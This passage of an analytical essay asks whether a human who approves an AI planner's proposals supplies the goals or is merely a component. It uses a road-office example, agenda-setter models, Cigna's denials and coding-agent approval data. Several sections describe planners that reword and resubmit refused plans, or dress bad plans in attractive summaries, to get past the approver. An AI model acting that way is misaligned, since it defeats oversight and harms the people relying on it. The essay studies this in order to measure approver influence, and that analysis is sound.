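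The same problem affects futarchy, a proposal to make decisions with betting markets. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* describes two markets in Tesla's share price, one if the company fires Elon Musk and one if he stays. Bets are cancelled in the market whose condition is not met. A higher price in the first market would not show that firing Musk raises the share price, because the board might fire him only when other things have also changed. *Decision Selection Bias* also distinguishes an estimate conditional on a decision from an estimate of the decision's effect. *Futarchy Is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* traces the point to a toy example from 2015.

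For an approval gate, the solution has the drawback of ignoring what the officer knows. Suppose resurfacing the hill road is worth 14 if the ground is dry and −10 if it is wet, with equal odds, and she checks the ground before she agrees. The job would average 2 if the crew went regardless, so the planner ranks it below a safe job worth 5. With her check it would average 7, because she would refuse if the ground were wet. The planner therefore puts the better job lower on the list, which is another reason to show her the whole list. Her check improves the choice of means, and she could do it just as well for an end that the county had set.

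### A quick choice from a menu

Drexler distinguishes tactical from strategic decisions to explain why people would keep choosing once AI systems choose better and faster. In tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence or high-frequency trading, speed matters so much that competitors will hand control to AI. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and people may disagree about what counts as success. For these, he argues, an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its abilities without giving up control.

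Human choice also allows a fast response, because people can approve plans in advance. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for very swift counterstrikes. The county could similarly approve a winter plan in October that sends out a crew at three in the morning without waking anyone to authorize it. For the rare surprise that no plan covers, Drexler accepts that someone short of time may have to make a "quick, gut choice" from the AI's menu, since the options are "presumably excellent".

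A quick choice from a menu can still supply an end. A driver who swerves into a fence to avoid a child shows in half a second what she cares about. A choice supplies an end if the options serve different ends and the person would have chosen differently had she wanted something else. An officer who picks road A over road B for repair because A frightens her has supplied an end. If the menu lists three stretches that are cheap to repair, she is choosing only a means. If she always takes the first item, whoever sets the order of the list makes the choice.

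The phrase "presumably excellent" also leaves open which standard the options meet. The planners need a standard to narrow hundreds of damaged roads to a menu of four. If the officer wrote the prompt, and it said "prevent deaths and never mind the cost this month", the standard is hers, even if she chooses hastily among four good ways to prevent deaths. If the standard came from the county's score or the planners' training, her gut choice can't replace it, because the planners have already used it to pick the four options.

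Drexler predicts that senior decision-makers will keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because giving up more control would add risk for diminishing benefit. This is plausible for generals and chief executives, but a road officer has much less say in how her job works, and the county could reduce her role to pressing a button without asking her.

### What Drexler concedes

Drexler does not expect everyone to build the kind of adviser he recommends. If developers compete and measure success by demand for their systems' output, they have an incentive to make advice appealing even when it is harmful, just as some news stories attract attention because they are false. He thinks competition already favours AI systems that strongly manipulate human choices, and will often continue to do so unless there is effective pressure against it. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot that had making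 conversations as long as possible among its training objectives. In the earlier example, a county that tried one proposal from each planner would see an average of 5.4 from the planner that takes account of acceptance and 3.0 from the one that ignores it, so it would probably keep the first.

He also concedes that agents may emerge when nobody intended to build them. Evolution produced powerful agents from simpler systems, and Drexler sees "no bright line between agents and non-agents". Interacting services could therefore develop agent-like behaviour, and he wants researchers to study how to avoid this. It could happen in the road office if the county kept renewing planners whose proposals were approved and dropping the rest. After a few rounds, the county might have a planner that was very good at getting approvals, although nobody had trained it for that. *The Open Agency Model* also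 includes the emergence of dangerous agents among the threats to plan for. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals, among the remaining risks, but treats these risks as problems for engineering and governance.

Alexander finds the picture sensible but doubts that planning can stay separate from agency. Humans choose which books to read and whose advice to seek based on their goals, and AI systems that did the same might outperform those that didn't. A planner that only gives its plans to a human is also less effective than an agent that acts on them, so he expects pressure to build the agent eventually. His readers pointed him to older arguments that AI tools tend to turn into agents.

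Alexander also writes that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had a worry that applies even if no AI system has ends of its own. AI services may be better at meeting objective criteria, such as clicks on a website, than vague ones, such as real value to its users. A planner can learn to reduce cost per mile, but "roads that people feel safe on" is much harder to score. An officer who was free to choose either end would get much better plans for reducing cost than for making people feel safe. Over the years she might drift towards the end that the planners serve well, even though she made every choice herself.

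### What the view predicts

If the human supplies the ends, changing her ends should change the outcome. Suppose the officer wants to save money in January but, after a fatal crash in February, cares only about dangerous roads. In an open agency, she rewrites the prompt, the same planners return different plans, she judges them by a different standard, and the crew goes to the most dangerous road. If the county replaced the planner with an equally capable one and her wishes stayed the same, the contractor or method might change, but the crew would still go to the most dangerous road. An office that sent its crew to Mill Lane throughout February would not fit Drexler's description, even if the officer had approved every booking.

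## The case that a compliant approver is one more component

The opposing view starts from an officer who accepts whatever the planner proposes. She passes plans to the executors without adding any goal to them, so the goal that the bookings serve must come from somewhere else. This argument came out of a debate about whether an AI system that only gives advice is safer than one that acts.

### AI that only advises

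In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was criticising the research institute for what he saw as its assumption that advanced AI would be an agent. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

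Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. The tool then shows its user the result, with the action's likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the two steps in most software, so the same calculation could be used in either program. Karnofsky calls it a category error to say that the tool "wants" something, and he sees no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

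By this definition the road planner is a tool, because it works out the best job and displays it. The executors carry out jobs, which is the agent's second step, and the officer stands between the planner and the executors. If she accepts everything, the office calculates the best job and then does it, as an agent would, except that it displays the job first.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed a similar case by email the year before. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, argued that an AI system that only makes predictions is unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program. The master program would query the AI for ways to reach some measurable goal and then act on the answers. In his example, the goal is to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the program repeatedly queries the AI about which data to send over the internet to do this.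 Together they would be a powerful system for removing oxygen, even though the predictor does not have that goal and the master program could not work out how to achieve it.

Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy. But he pointed out that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you manage to connect the two, which he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do. A road office with AI executors has already made the equivalent connection, and only the officer's answer keeps the executors from acting.

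Tallinn's master program holds the goal and acts on the answers, while a compliant officer only passes the answers on. His example therefore shows that a system can behave as an agent even though its adviser has no goals, but it doesn't show where the system's goal comes from when the officer contributes none.

The system's goal may come from the adviser. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes an old reply by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to people who propose an AI that just answers questions. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think, including what information to gather and which response to give. Even saying "7:30" when a friend asks the time depends on pursuing goals, though it doesn't seem to. The person who answers looked at a watch she had bought for that purpose, using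 skills she had learned as a baby.

The road planner needs some standard for picking one job out of hundreds, but it can have one without having a goal about roads. A program can rank stretches by cost per mile equally well whether or not a crew ever goes out. The ranking starts to steer what happens on the roads only when somebody reliably acts on it, as a compliant officer does every week.

Bostrom's classification also makes the gap between advising and acting look narrow. As the guide summarises it, the classification includes oracles, genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range objectives on their own. A genie or a sovereign might describe what it will do before doing it, much as the road planner does on Mondays. Bostrom thinks each type could more or less imitate the others. The guide adds that human oversight and a machine's own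 goal-directedness are broadly substitutes, because the more a person directs a machine, the less it needs to direct itself. If so, when an officer stops directing the planner, something else has to direct it.

### The argument and its main premise

Applied to the road office, the argument runs as follows:

1. The planner proposes the job that ranks highest by some standard.
2. The officer accepts whatever it proposes.
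3. The executors carry out what she accepts.
4. So the crew goes where the planner's standard sends it, exactly as it would if there were no gate.
5. If an observer could predict the bookings of the office without a gate by supposing that it pursues low cost, she can predict the bookings of the office with a gate in the same way.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which requires that the officer has accepted every plan so far and is also disposed to accept plans she would not have chosen. Otherwise, the bookings may match the planner's standard only while the planner proposes things she likes. Compliance is also a matter of degree. Suppose the planner proposes something she doesn't want in 30 weeks of the year. If she refuses 2% of those plans, she interferes about once every 20 months. If she refuses half of them, she interferes 15 times a year, and step 4 fails unless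 the planner can get around her.

Even a diligent and confident officer can be compliant. In *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, Armstrong observes that the most effective plan for a large goal will usually be a long series of instructions to fund this laboratory, email that politician and type these commands, rather than a short phrase that anyone can judge. The person who decides therefore depends on the AI system's summary. Armstrong worries that if developers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was good, the system could rate a terrible plan with an attractive description very highly. An officer who reads "urgent repair on a school route" and never learns that the school closed in 2019 may refuse every plan she recognises as bad and still let the planner decide where the crew goes.

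Competition pushes in the same direction. Tallinn expected rival groups with powerful AI systems to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a person. The reading-group guide similarly says that oversight might be a small burden if someone only has to check in once a day, but a large one if she has to understand every decision. Even Karnofsky, who wanted people to stay in charge, imagined letting a tool skip some steps in the human review of its data-collection proposals once those steps were clearly working as intended. Each such change can be sensible by itself, but a county that makes enough of them will have an officer who approves plans without affecting them.

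### Does the office count as an agent?

Step 5 claims only that the office is predictable in the way an agent is. Miehling and colleagues offer a definition that asks for more. On their account, a system has "functional agency" if it meets three conditions, and the road office can meet all of them with the officer inside:

- *Action generation.* The system can produce actions, based on information from its surroundings, that move it towards some objective. The office turns inspection records and prices into bookings, and if the objective is low cost, the bookings serve it.
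- *An outcome model.* The system can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. The planner estimates what each repair will cost and how long it will last, and the executors' reports tell it when an estimate was wrong.
- *Adaptation.* When the relation between actions and outcomes changes, the system can change its behaviour so as to do as well as before or better. If cheap patches start to crack within a month, the planner switches to a thicker surface that costs less over the year.

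An office whose planner always took the lowest quote would fail the last condition, as the thermostat does.

All three conditions come in degrees. A thermostat acts only on its latest reading, a self-driving car on a running estimate of its own state, and a person on flexible beliefs. Outcome models range from correlations, to knowledge of what an action would cause, to the ability to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Miehling and colleagues put humans at the top of all three scales and rated the language models of early 2025 much lower, judging that their outcome models consisted of correlations.

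Adding a compliant officer does not make an office more of an agent, because her abilities count towards its agency only as far as they affect what it does. She may realise that the February crash would not have happened if the crew had mended the junction in January. But if she then accepts another week on Mill Lane, her insight has no effect on the bookings.

The office can still count as an agentic system even though she is passive. The main idea in Miehling and colleagues' paper is that a whole can have a high level of functional agency even if many of its components have little. This idea supports the view that she is a component of an agentic system, but only weakly, since the planner and executors would meet the same three conditions if the county removed the gate. She counts as a component because the software cannot book a crew until she approves.

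The definition also takes the objective as given and covers only autonomy in means. Miehling and colleagues regard generating one's own goals as a stronger condition. An office has functional agency if it finds ever better ways to fix the most dangerous road because the officer told it to, or if it finds ever better ways to lower its cost per mile. The definition doesn't settle which goal a given office pursues, or whether that goal is its own.

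When one AI agent divides a task and hands part of it to another, it sets the other agent's goal. Later in the paper, Miehling and colleagues conclude from this that the pair has "a degree of goal autonomy" that neither agent has alone. The longer the chain of subgoals, the less the original human task constrains the intermediate ones. In the road office, "fix the most dangerous road" might become "keep two crews available for emergencies", then "avoid jobs that take more than three days", and finally a booking on Mill Lane. The officer sees the booking but not the steps that led to it.

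The term "goal autonomy" overstates this. Keeping two crews available is still a means if the planner would stop doing it on learning that it was delaying work on the dangerous road. It becomes more like an end if the office keeps crews free after the reason for doing so has gone. Chains of subgoals make this drift possible, and a compliant officer will not catch it, but a long chain is not itself evidence of drift.

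### What a refusal does

So far the argument has assumed an officer who says yes. But the planner's choice can prevail even when she usually says no, because a planner that revises its plans learns from each refusal. In the definition's terms, the refusal updates its outcome model to predict that this plan, described this way, will not lead to a booking.

A planner can adapt to the officer's refusals without pursuing her goals. If its objective is to give her what she wants, her refusal of plan B is a reason to offer plan A. If its objective is low cost, her refusal is more of an obstacle, and the planner looks for a way around it.

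Suppose the officer is careful and wrongly approves only 5% of bad plans, meaning ones she would refuse if she understood them. The planner rewords and resubmits each plan she refuses, and she judges each version independently. The chance that she refuses 20 versions in a row is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so the chance that she approves at least one is about 64%.

| Versions the planner may submit | Chance that a bad plan gets through |
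|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

This officer refuses 19 of every 20 bad plans she sees, but with enough attempts the office still books nearly as many bad jobs as it would with a compliant officer.

The calculation assumes that her judgements are independent, which they rarely are, because someone who has spotted the flaw in a plan will usually spot it again. If she remembers every refused plan and never changes her mind, the chance that a bad plan gets through stays at 5% however often the planner resubmits it. Suppose instead that she, or the software, recognises a reworded plan 80% of the time and refuses it at once. Each resubmission then has a 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% chance of success, and the chance that the plan gets through in 20 attempts falls from 64% to about 22%.

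The planner's memory has the opposite effect if the planner is trying to get approval, because it learns from each refusal what to change, especially when the refusal comes with a reason. If its chance of success rises from 5% on the first attempt to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% on the next four, a bad plan is approved within five attempts 56% of the time, compared with 23% if the planner learns nothing.

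The county could also limit resubmissions. With at most three versions of each plan, a bad plan gets through 14% of the time. The limit would also block a few good plans. If the officer wrongly refuses 10% of good plans, and again judges each version independently, she would refuse all three versions of a good plan in one case in a thousand.

This limit needs a rule for when two plans count as versions of the same plan. If the planner divides Mill Lane into four short jobs and each counts as new, it gets 12 attempts instead of three, and the chance that at least one job is approved is 46%. The limit works better if it applies to the road or to the week, but then the officer has to be willing to let the crew stand idle once the attempts run out.

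### Agreement, the power to refuse and the written task

An officer may accept every plan because every plan is good. In that case the office is doing what she wants, and it would be odd to call her a mere component just because she agrees with the planner.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that an approver is merely complying. An officer agrees with a plan, in the sense used here, if she accepts it and would have refused it had it not served her ends. She merely complies if she would have accepted it either way. Two officers could each review 100 plans and approve 95. The first approves the 95 that serve her ends and refuses the five that don't. Only 40 of the second officer's plans serve her ends, and she refuses five of the 100 more or less at random, so about 57 of the plans she approves are ones she did not want. Their approval rates are identical, but the first officer agrees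 with the plans she approves and the second merely complies.

The officer can agree with plans without studying each one. Most drivers follow Google Maps without checking every turn because it has taken them where they wanted to go before. Their trust reflects their goals as long as they would withdraw it after arriving in the wrong town a few times. Similarly, an officer who approves plans unread agrees with them indirectly if she would start reading them again when the accident figures got worse. She is only complying if she would keep approving them unread anyway, or if nobody shows her the figures.

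A different objection is that a person who could refuse is unlike a machine part that cannot. Armstrong gives the example of an AI system that could reach its goal through a plan that begins with killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start carrying out the plan itself, but a system that relies on people would gain nothing by proposing it, because they would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. The power to refuse changes which plans are worth proposing, even if nobody ever uses it. A road planner that has learned that the officer will never leave a school crossing broken may stop proposing jobs that would do so. She will then have accepted every recorded proposal, even though her goals ruled out some plans in advance.

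Armstrong himself is more pessimistic and concludes that the system would favour plans that people don't want to stop until it is too late. A reader commented on his essay that if a plan's success depends on whether people accept it, the AI has a reason both to describe bad plans attractively and to leave out plans that people would hate. Drexler's proposal to rate plans as though the client will follow them removes both reasons, so the client has to filter out unwanted plans by refusing them.

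The power to refuse makes a difference, but many machine parts have something like it. A fuse may carry current for years and then cut it the first time the current gets too high, and it is still a component, though an important one. An officer who would stop only an outrageous plan resembles a fuse. She keeps the office within certain limits, but the planner's standard still determines which road gets the crew within them.

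Unlike a fuse, the approver can change the limits for her own reasons. After a fatal crash, she might refuse plans she would have accepted in January. If she would actually do this, she isn't compliant and the argument doesn't apply to her. If she wouldn't, her ability to do it has no effect on the bookings, though it may matter a great deal in deciding who is to blame for the next crash.

The objection that narrows the argument most is that the approver may have set the task. A driver who enters Leeds into a navigation app and then obeys every instruction is completely compliant, but she still chose the destination. Karnofsky pictured advanced AI this way, as a general-purpose version of Google Maps. He thought it would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone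 connecting it to a program with a strange goal.

If the officer wrote "fix the most dangerous road" and the planner faithfully looks for that road, the office is pursuing her goal, however quickly she approves the plans. But she set that goal when she wrote the task, and her approvals added nothing to it. A compliant approver therefore contributes no goals by approving, though she may have contributed them in another role. In many offices someone else sets the task, and the county may have written this one years before the officer arrived.

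Writing the task also doesn't settle every case. Miehling and colleagues draw on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that nobody can state in advance what she would want in every situation. Contracts therefore assign "residual control rights", which determine who decides when the contract is silent. Miehling and colleagues suggest that people should keep these rights over long-term strategy, new tasks that call for value judgements, and decisions with serious or irreversible safety risks. Suppose two roads tie for most dangerous, and one needs a cheap repair on a quiet lane while the other needs an expensive one outside a hospital. The written task doesn't specify which to repair first. That choice formally belongs to the officer, but it passes to the planner if she accepts whatever appears on the screen.

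Someone who sets a task and then approves whatever the planner proposes also can't discover that the planner has misread the task. In Karnofsky's picture, the user looks at the route, sees that it leads to the wrong place and changes the settings. The reading-group guide suggests that even a careful look may not always be enough. An AI system has to summarise its plan for the user, and if it has misunderstood her values, it can't point out a detail that it doesn't know she would mind. An officer who doesn't look at all depends entirely on the planner having understood her the first time.

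### If the officer changes her mind

If a compliant approver is one more component, changing her goals should not change the outcome. After the fatal crash in February, the officer's priority shifts from saving money to safety, but the crew still goes to Mill Lane. If the county then installs a planner that ranks jobs by accidents prevented, the crew goes to the junction instead, even though the officer's priority has not changed again.

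This supports the view only if her new wishes can reach the planner solely through her approvals. If she rewrites the task in February and the crew moves, she has changed the outcome as the task's author, which the view allows. The two goals must also require the crew to be on different roads that week.

An officer who reads every plan but faces unlimited resubmissions would leave a slightly different record. Her refusals would jump in February, but the planner would try new justifications until she accepted one, and the crew would still end up on Mill Lane a few days late.

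## Measuring how much the approver changes the outcome

The two views disagree about whether a change in the officer's wishes will send the crew to a different road. An investigator can therefore settle part of the dispute about a given office by measuring how much the approver changes what happens. The approval rate, which is the share of proposals that the approver accepts, does not measure her influence, though it looks relevant and most operators already have it. A model from the study of public spending shows why.

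### Three officers who approve every budget

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body that proposes a budget to voters, who can only accept or reject it. The body wants to spend as much as it can. If the voters reject the budget, spending defaults to a level that the law sets and the body cannot change, such as zero or last year's figure.

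Suppose the county's AI planner also drafts the yearly road budget. The county scores it on miles mended, so it pushes towards £10 million. The officer's ideal is £4 million, and if she refuses, the budget stays at £2 million. She dislikes overspending and underspending equally. Refusing would leave her £2 million away from her ideal, so she accepts any budget that is no further away than that, which means anything from £2 million to £6 million. A planner that has learned this proposes £6 million, and she approves. (Romer and Rosenthal also count a tie as a yes.)

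If her ideal rises to £5 million, refusing would leave spending £3 million below it, so she accepts anything from £2 million to £8 million, and the planner proposes £8 million. The planner proposes £10 million to a compliant officer, whatever her ideal is. All three officers have a 100% approval rate, but the county spends £6 million, £8 million or £10 million depending on which of them it employs.

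If her ideal is *a* and the default is a lower figure *d*, the planner can get 2*a* − *d*, up to its own target of 10. The outcome therefore depends on the default as well as on the officer. An officer who wants £4 million would accept up to £5 million if refusing left her with £3 million, and up to £8 million if refusing left her with nothing. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay to avoid keeping it, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition.

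Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, school districts that lost a budget vote were often left with little or no money. From 1987 to 1990, they could keep spending at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a no vote. A county could likewise strengthen its officer's position, without retraining her or the planner, by letting last year's budget stand when she refuses a new one.

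In the model, the planner knows the officer's limit exactly. If the planner wrongly guesses £7 million, she refuses and the budget stays at £2 million. Her approval rate drops, then climbs back to 100% as the planner learns her limit, even though she hasn't changed. A rising approval rate can therefore mean that the plans have improved, that the officer has stopped reading them, or that the planner has learned how much she will accept.

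The model also covers only one vote, and Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged in *The Setter Model* how much structure it imposes. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the proposer make a series of offers to a group of voters. They found that, under a broad condition on preferences, the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the default. A proposer might therefore have more influence over a committee of approvers than over a single officer with settled preferences, who won't trade the budget she has for one she likes less.

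### Two better measures

The *gate effect* is the share of outcomes that would differ if the software approved everything automatically. When outcomes are amounts, the average size of the difference is also useful. The *standard effect* is how much outcomes change when only the approver's standard for a good plan changes.

| Officer | Approval rate | Budget with her at the gate | Budget with automatic approval | Budget if she came to want £1 million more |
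|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants £4 million | 100% | £6 million | £10 million | £8 million |
| Wants £5 million | 100% | £8 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| Compliant, wants £4 million | 100% | £10 million | £10 million | £10 million |

By both measures the compliant officer scores zero and the others do not.

An investigator needs to measure both the gate effect and the standard effect. An officer who wants £10 million herself has a gate effect of zero, because removing her would change nothing, and on that evidence alone she looks compliant. But if she came to want £4 million, the budget would fall to £6 million, so she has a standard effect, and she approves because she agrees. If an officer decides by tossing a coin, the budget is £2 million in half the years and £10 million in the rest. Her gate effect is 50%, but her standard effect is zero because what she wants doesn't change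 the budget.

The size and direction of the change in her standard also matter. Raising her ideal from £6 million to £7 million doesn't change the outcome, because the planner already gets its target of £10 million. Testing only that change would make her look compliant. Lowering her ideal from £6 million to £4 million would reveal her influence.

An approver can change the outcome a lot without getting what she wants. When the first officer's ideal budget rises by £1 million, the actual budget rises by £2 million, twice as much as if she set it herself. But she likes that budget no better than the one she would have had by refusing.

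### How to run the measurements

The log is the easiest source to use, provided it records every proposal, every answer and the road the crew finally mended. The investigator treats each refusal as an approval and counts the weeks in which the crew would have mended a different road. Suppose the officer refuses the first proposal in eight weeks out of 50, but in five of those weeks she later accepts a reworded plan for the same road. Her refusals changed which road was mended in only three weeks, so the estimated gate effect is 6%. The share of weeks with a refusal, 16%, overstates the effect.

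This estimate can also be far too low. It holds the planner's proposals fixed, so it leaves out every plan that the planner never proposed because the approver would have refused it. In the budget example, the estimate is zero for all three officers. To include those plans, the county has to run the planner again on the same inspection records, with automatic approval and enough time for the planner to learn that any plan will be approved. Mozannar and colleagues' test setting, in which the system approved every action, is an example of this kind of automatic approval.

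A planner built on a language model may propose different jobs when rerun on identical records, so the county should first run it twice with the officer in place and see how often the two runs disagree. One difference can also cause others. If the crew mends Mill Lane in March in only one run, the two April lists will differ too, unless the investigator starts each week from the real records. A short log also can't rule out a small effect. If 50 independent weeks show no difference, the true gate effect could still be as high as about 6%, or one booking in 17, at the usual 95% confidence.

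To test what the approver notices, the county slips a plan with a known flaw into her queue, makes sure that the executors can't act on it, and records her answer. The county also needs to know how often she refuses sound plans. If she refuses 30% of the faulty plans and 28% of the sound ones, she is hardly telling them apart, whereas refusing only 2% of the sound ones would show that she can.

The flaw planted in a test plan determines what the test measures. A plan to resurface a road that closed years ago tests whether the approver reads the plans. To learn whether her ends make a difference, the county should plant competent plans that serve the wrong end. For example, if she said on Monday that she wanted the most dangerous road fixed, the county could submit a well-priced job on Mill Lane, which is less dangerous. An approver looks more influential than she is when the flaws are obvious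 or when she knows she is being tested. Tests also overstate her influence because a refusal stops the plan for good, whereas in normal work the planner might try again until she accepted.

Swapping reviewers comes closest to measuring the standard effect. Two officers write down their standards in advance, one putting safety first and the other cost, and the county draws lots each Monday to decide who reviews the plans that week. The planner, the records and the written task stay the same. If the new officer also rewrote the task, the comparison would mix her influence as approver with her influence as author. The investigator then compares which roads were mended under each officer, not how often each officer approved plans.

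The county makes only one decision a week, so it would need about 100 weeks with each officer to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in how often the crew goes to the most dangerous road. It could instead show both officers 200 old proposals in an afternoon, but the planner would then have no chance to adapt to the officers. Live swaps can also mislead if the planner has spent a year learning one officer's limits and keeps making proposals designed for her after she is replaced. The effect of a swap may be quite different after a few months.

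### Bulk denials at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna used a system of this kind before today's AI planners existed, with software proposing denials and doctors approving them. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, described the system in 2023 with The Capitol Forum, drawing on internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. An algorithm flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

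The speed alone suggests a very low standard effect, because a doctor can't apply her own standard to a file she hasn't opened. A 2014 corporate presentation gives a more direct indication. At the time, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead the company to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. They could forecast the denials from a change to the list, with no change of doctors. Although this was only a forecast, Cigna trusted it enough to add the test.

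Changing the reviewer also changed the outcome of one Cigna denial. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had needed to confirm a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside doctor read the record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. We can't infer much about the other 300,000 denials from one reversal, and patients who appeal are probably those with the strongest cases or the most patience. Cigna expected only 5% to appeal. Outside review of a random sample of denials would provide an estimate of how often a different reviewer would reverse them.

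Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The doctors' monthly figures covered only denials, so they don't show how many claims the software passed for payment.

The dispute has since moved to a federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of denying thousands of claims en masse without meaningful medical review. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment. By August 2026 the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) named two plaintiffs, and Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials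 Suit*, reported that on 30 October they asked to represent a class of 3 million people. The case had not reached trial, so the court had not tested ProPublica's account of how the doctors worked. The three failed claims are a practical reason for anyone who keeps a log to record the route each decision took.

### How developers approve coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A single approval rate would hide this difference. The 39% also doesn't measure how much users change the outcome, because a user may reject a plan over one detail and then accept almost the same plan.

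The 97% also excludes commands that never triggered a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate could reflect good judgement. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

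The decline within sessions is the most informative result, because it suggests that repetition itself makes people compliant approvers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, and because Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. The announcement also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so some of the 13.6% may be chance. The test concerned danger, on which nearly all developers agree, so it doesn't measure how often a developer stops a safe command because it serves the wrong purpose.

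People can also step in without waiting for an approval prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share is over 40% by the time users reach 750 sessions, and that experienced users interrupt the agent in roughly 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A log of approvals alone would omit these interruptions and make experienced users look less involved. Experienced users may also be people who like independent agents and so kept using one. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to preferences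 they already had.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default approver for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Manual approval returns if the agent can't make progress after the classifier has blocked it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. For most commands in these sessions, one AI component now checks another, and the developer can contribute only through the task, the plan or an interruption.

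### Code review when output doubles

Software companies use an approval gate in which a colleague reviews a developer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this gate at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

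The company reached the target after ten months. By then the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The gate changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
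| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. An operator who watched only the share of pull requests that got through would have seen a small decline and might have concluded that reviewers had become stricter.

These figures measure attention, which is necessary for influence but doesn't guarantee it. After the reviews disappeared, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, whereas one would expect it to rise if those reviews had often stopped bad code. The reviews may not have been changing much, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, since their measures don't cover outages or code that is hard to maintain. The measures also don't show whether the company still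 wanted the features it was shipping, which is where a reviewer's goals would matter.

Reviewers were still checking AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The problem seems to have been the total amount of review work. These results come from one company, which gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools and did not assign the tools at random.

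*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less uniform pattern in open-source AI research code. From early 2024 to mid-2026, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. The steepest fall was among "fleet operators", whose work showed heavy automation. Others reviewed less than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. These contributors already got less review than average before they had agents, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

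### Who sets the priorities at OpenAI

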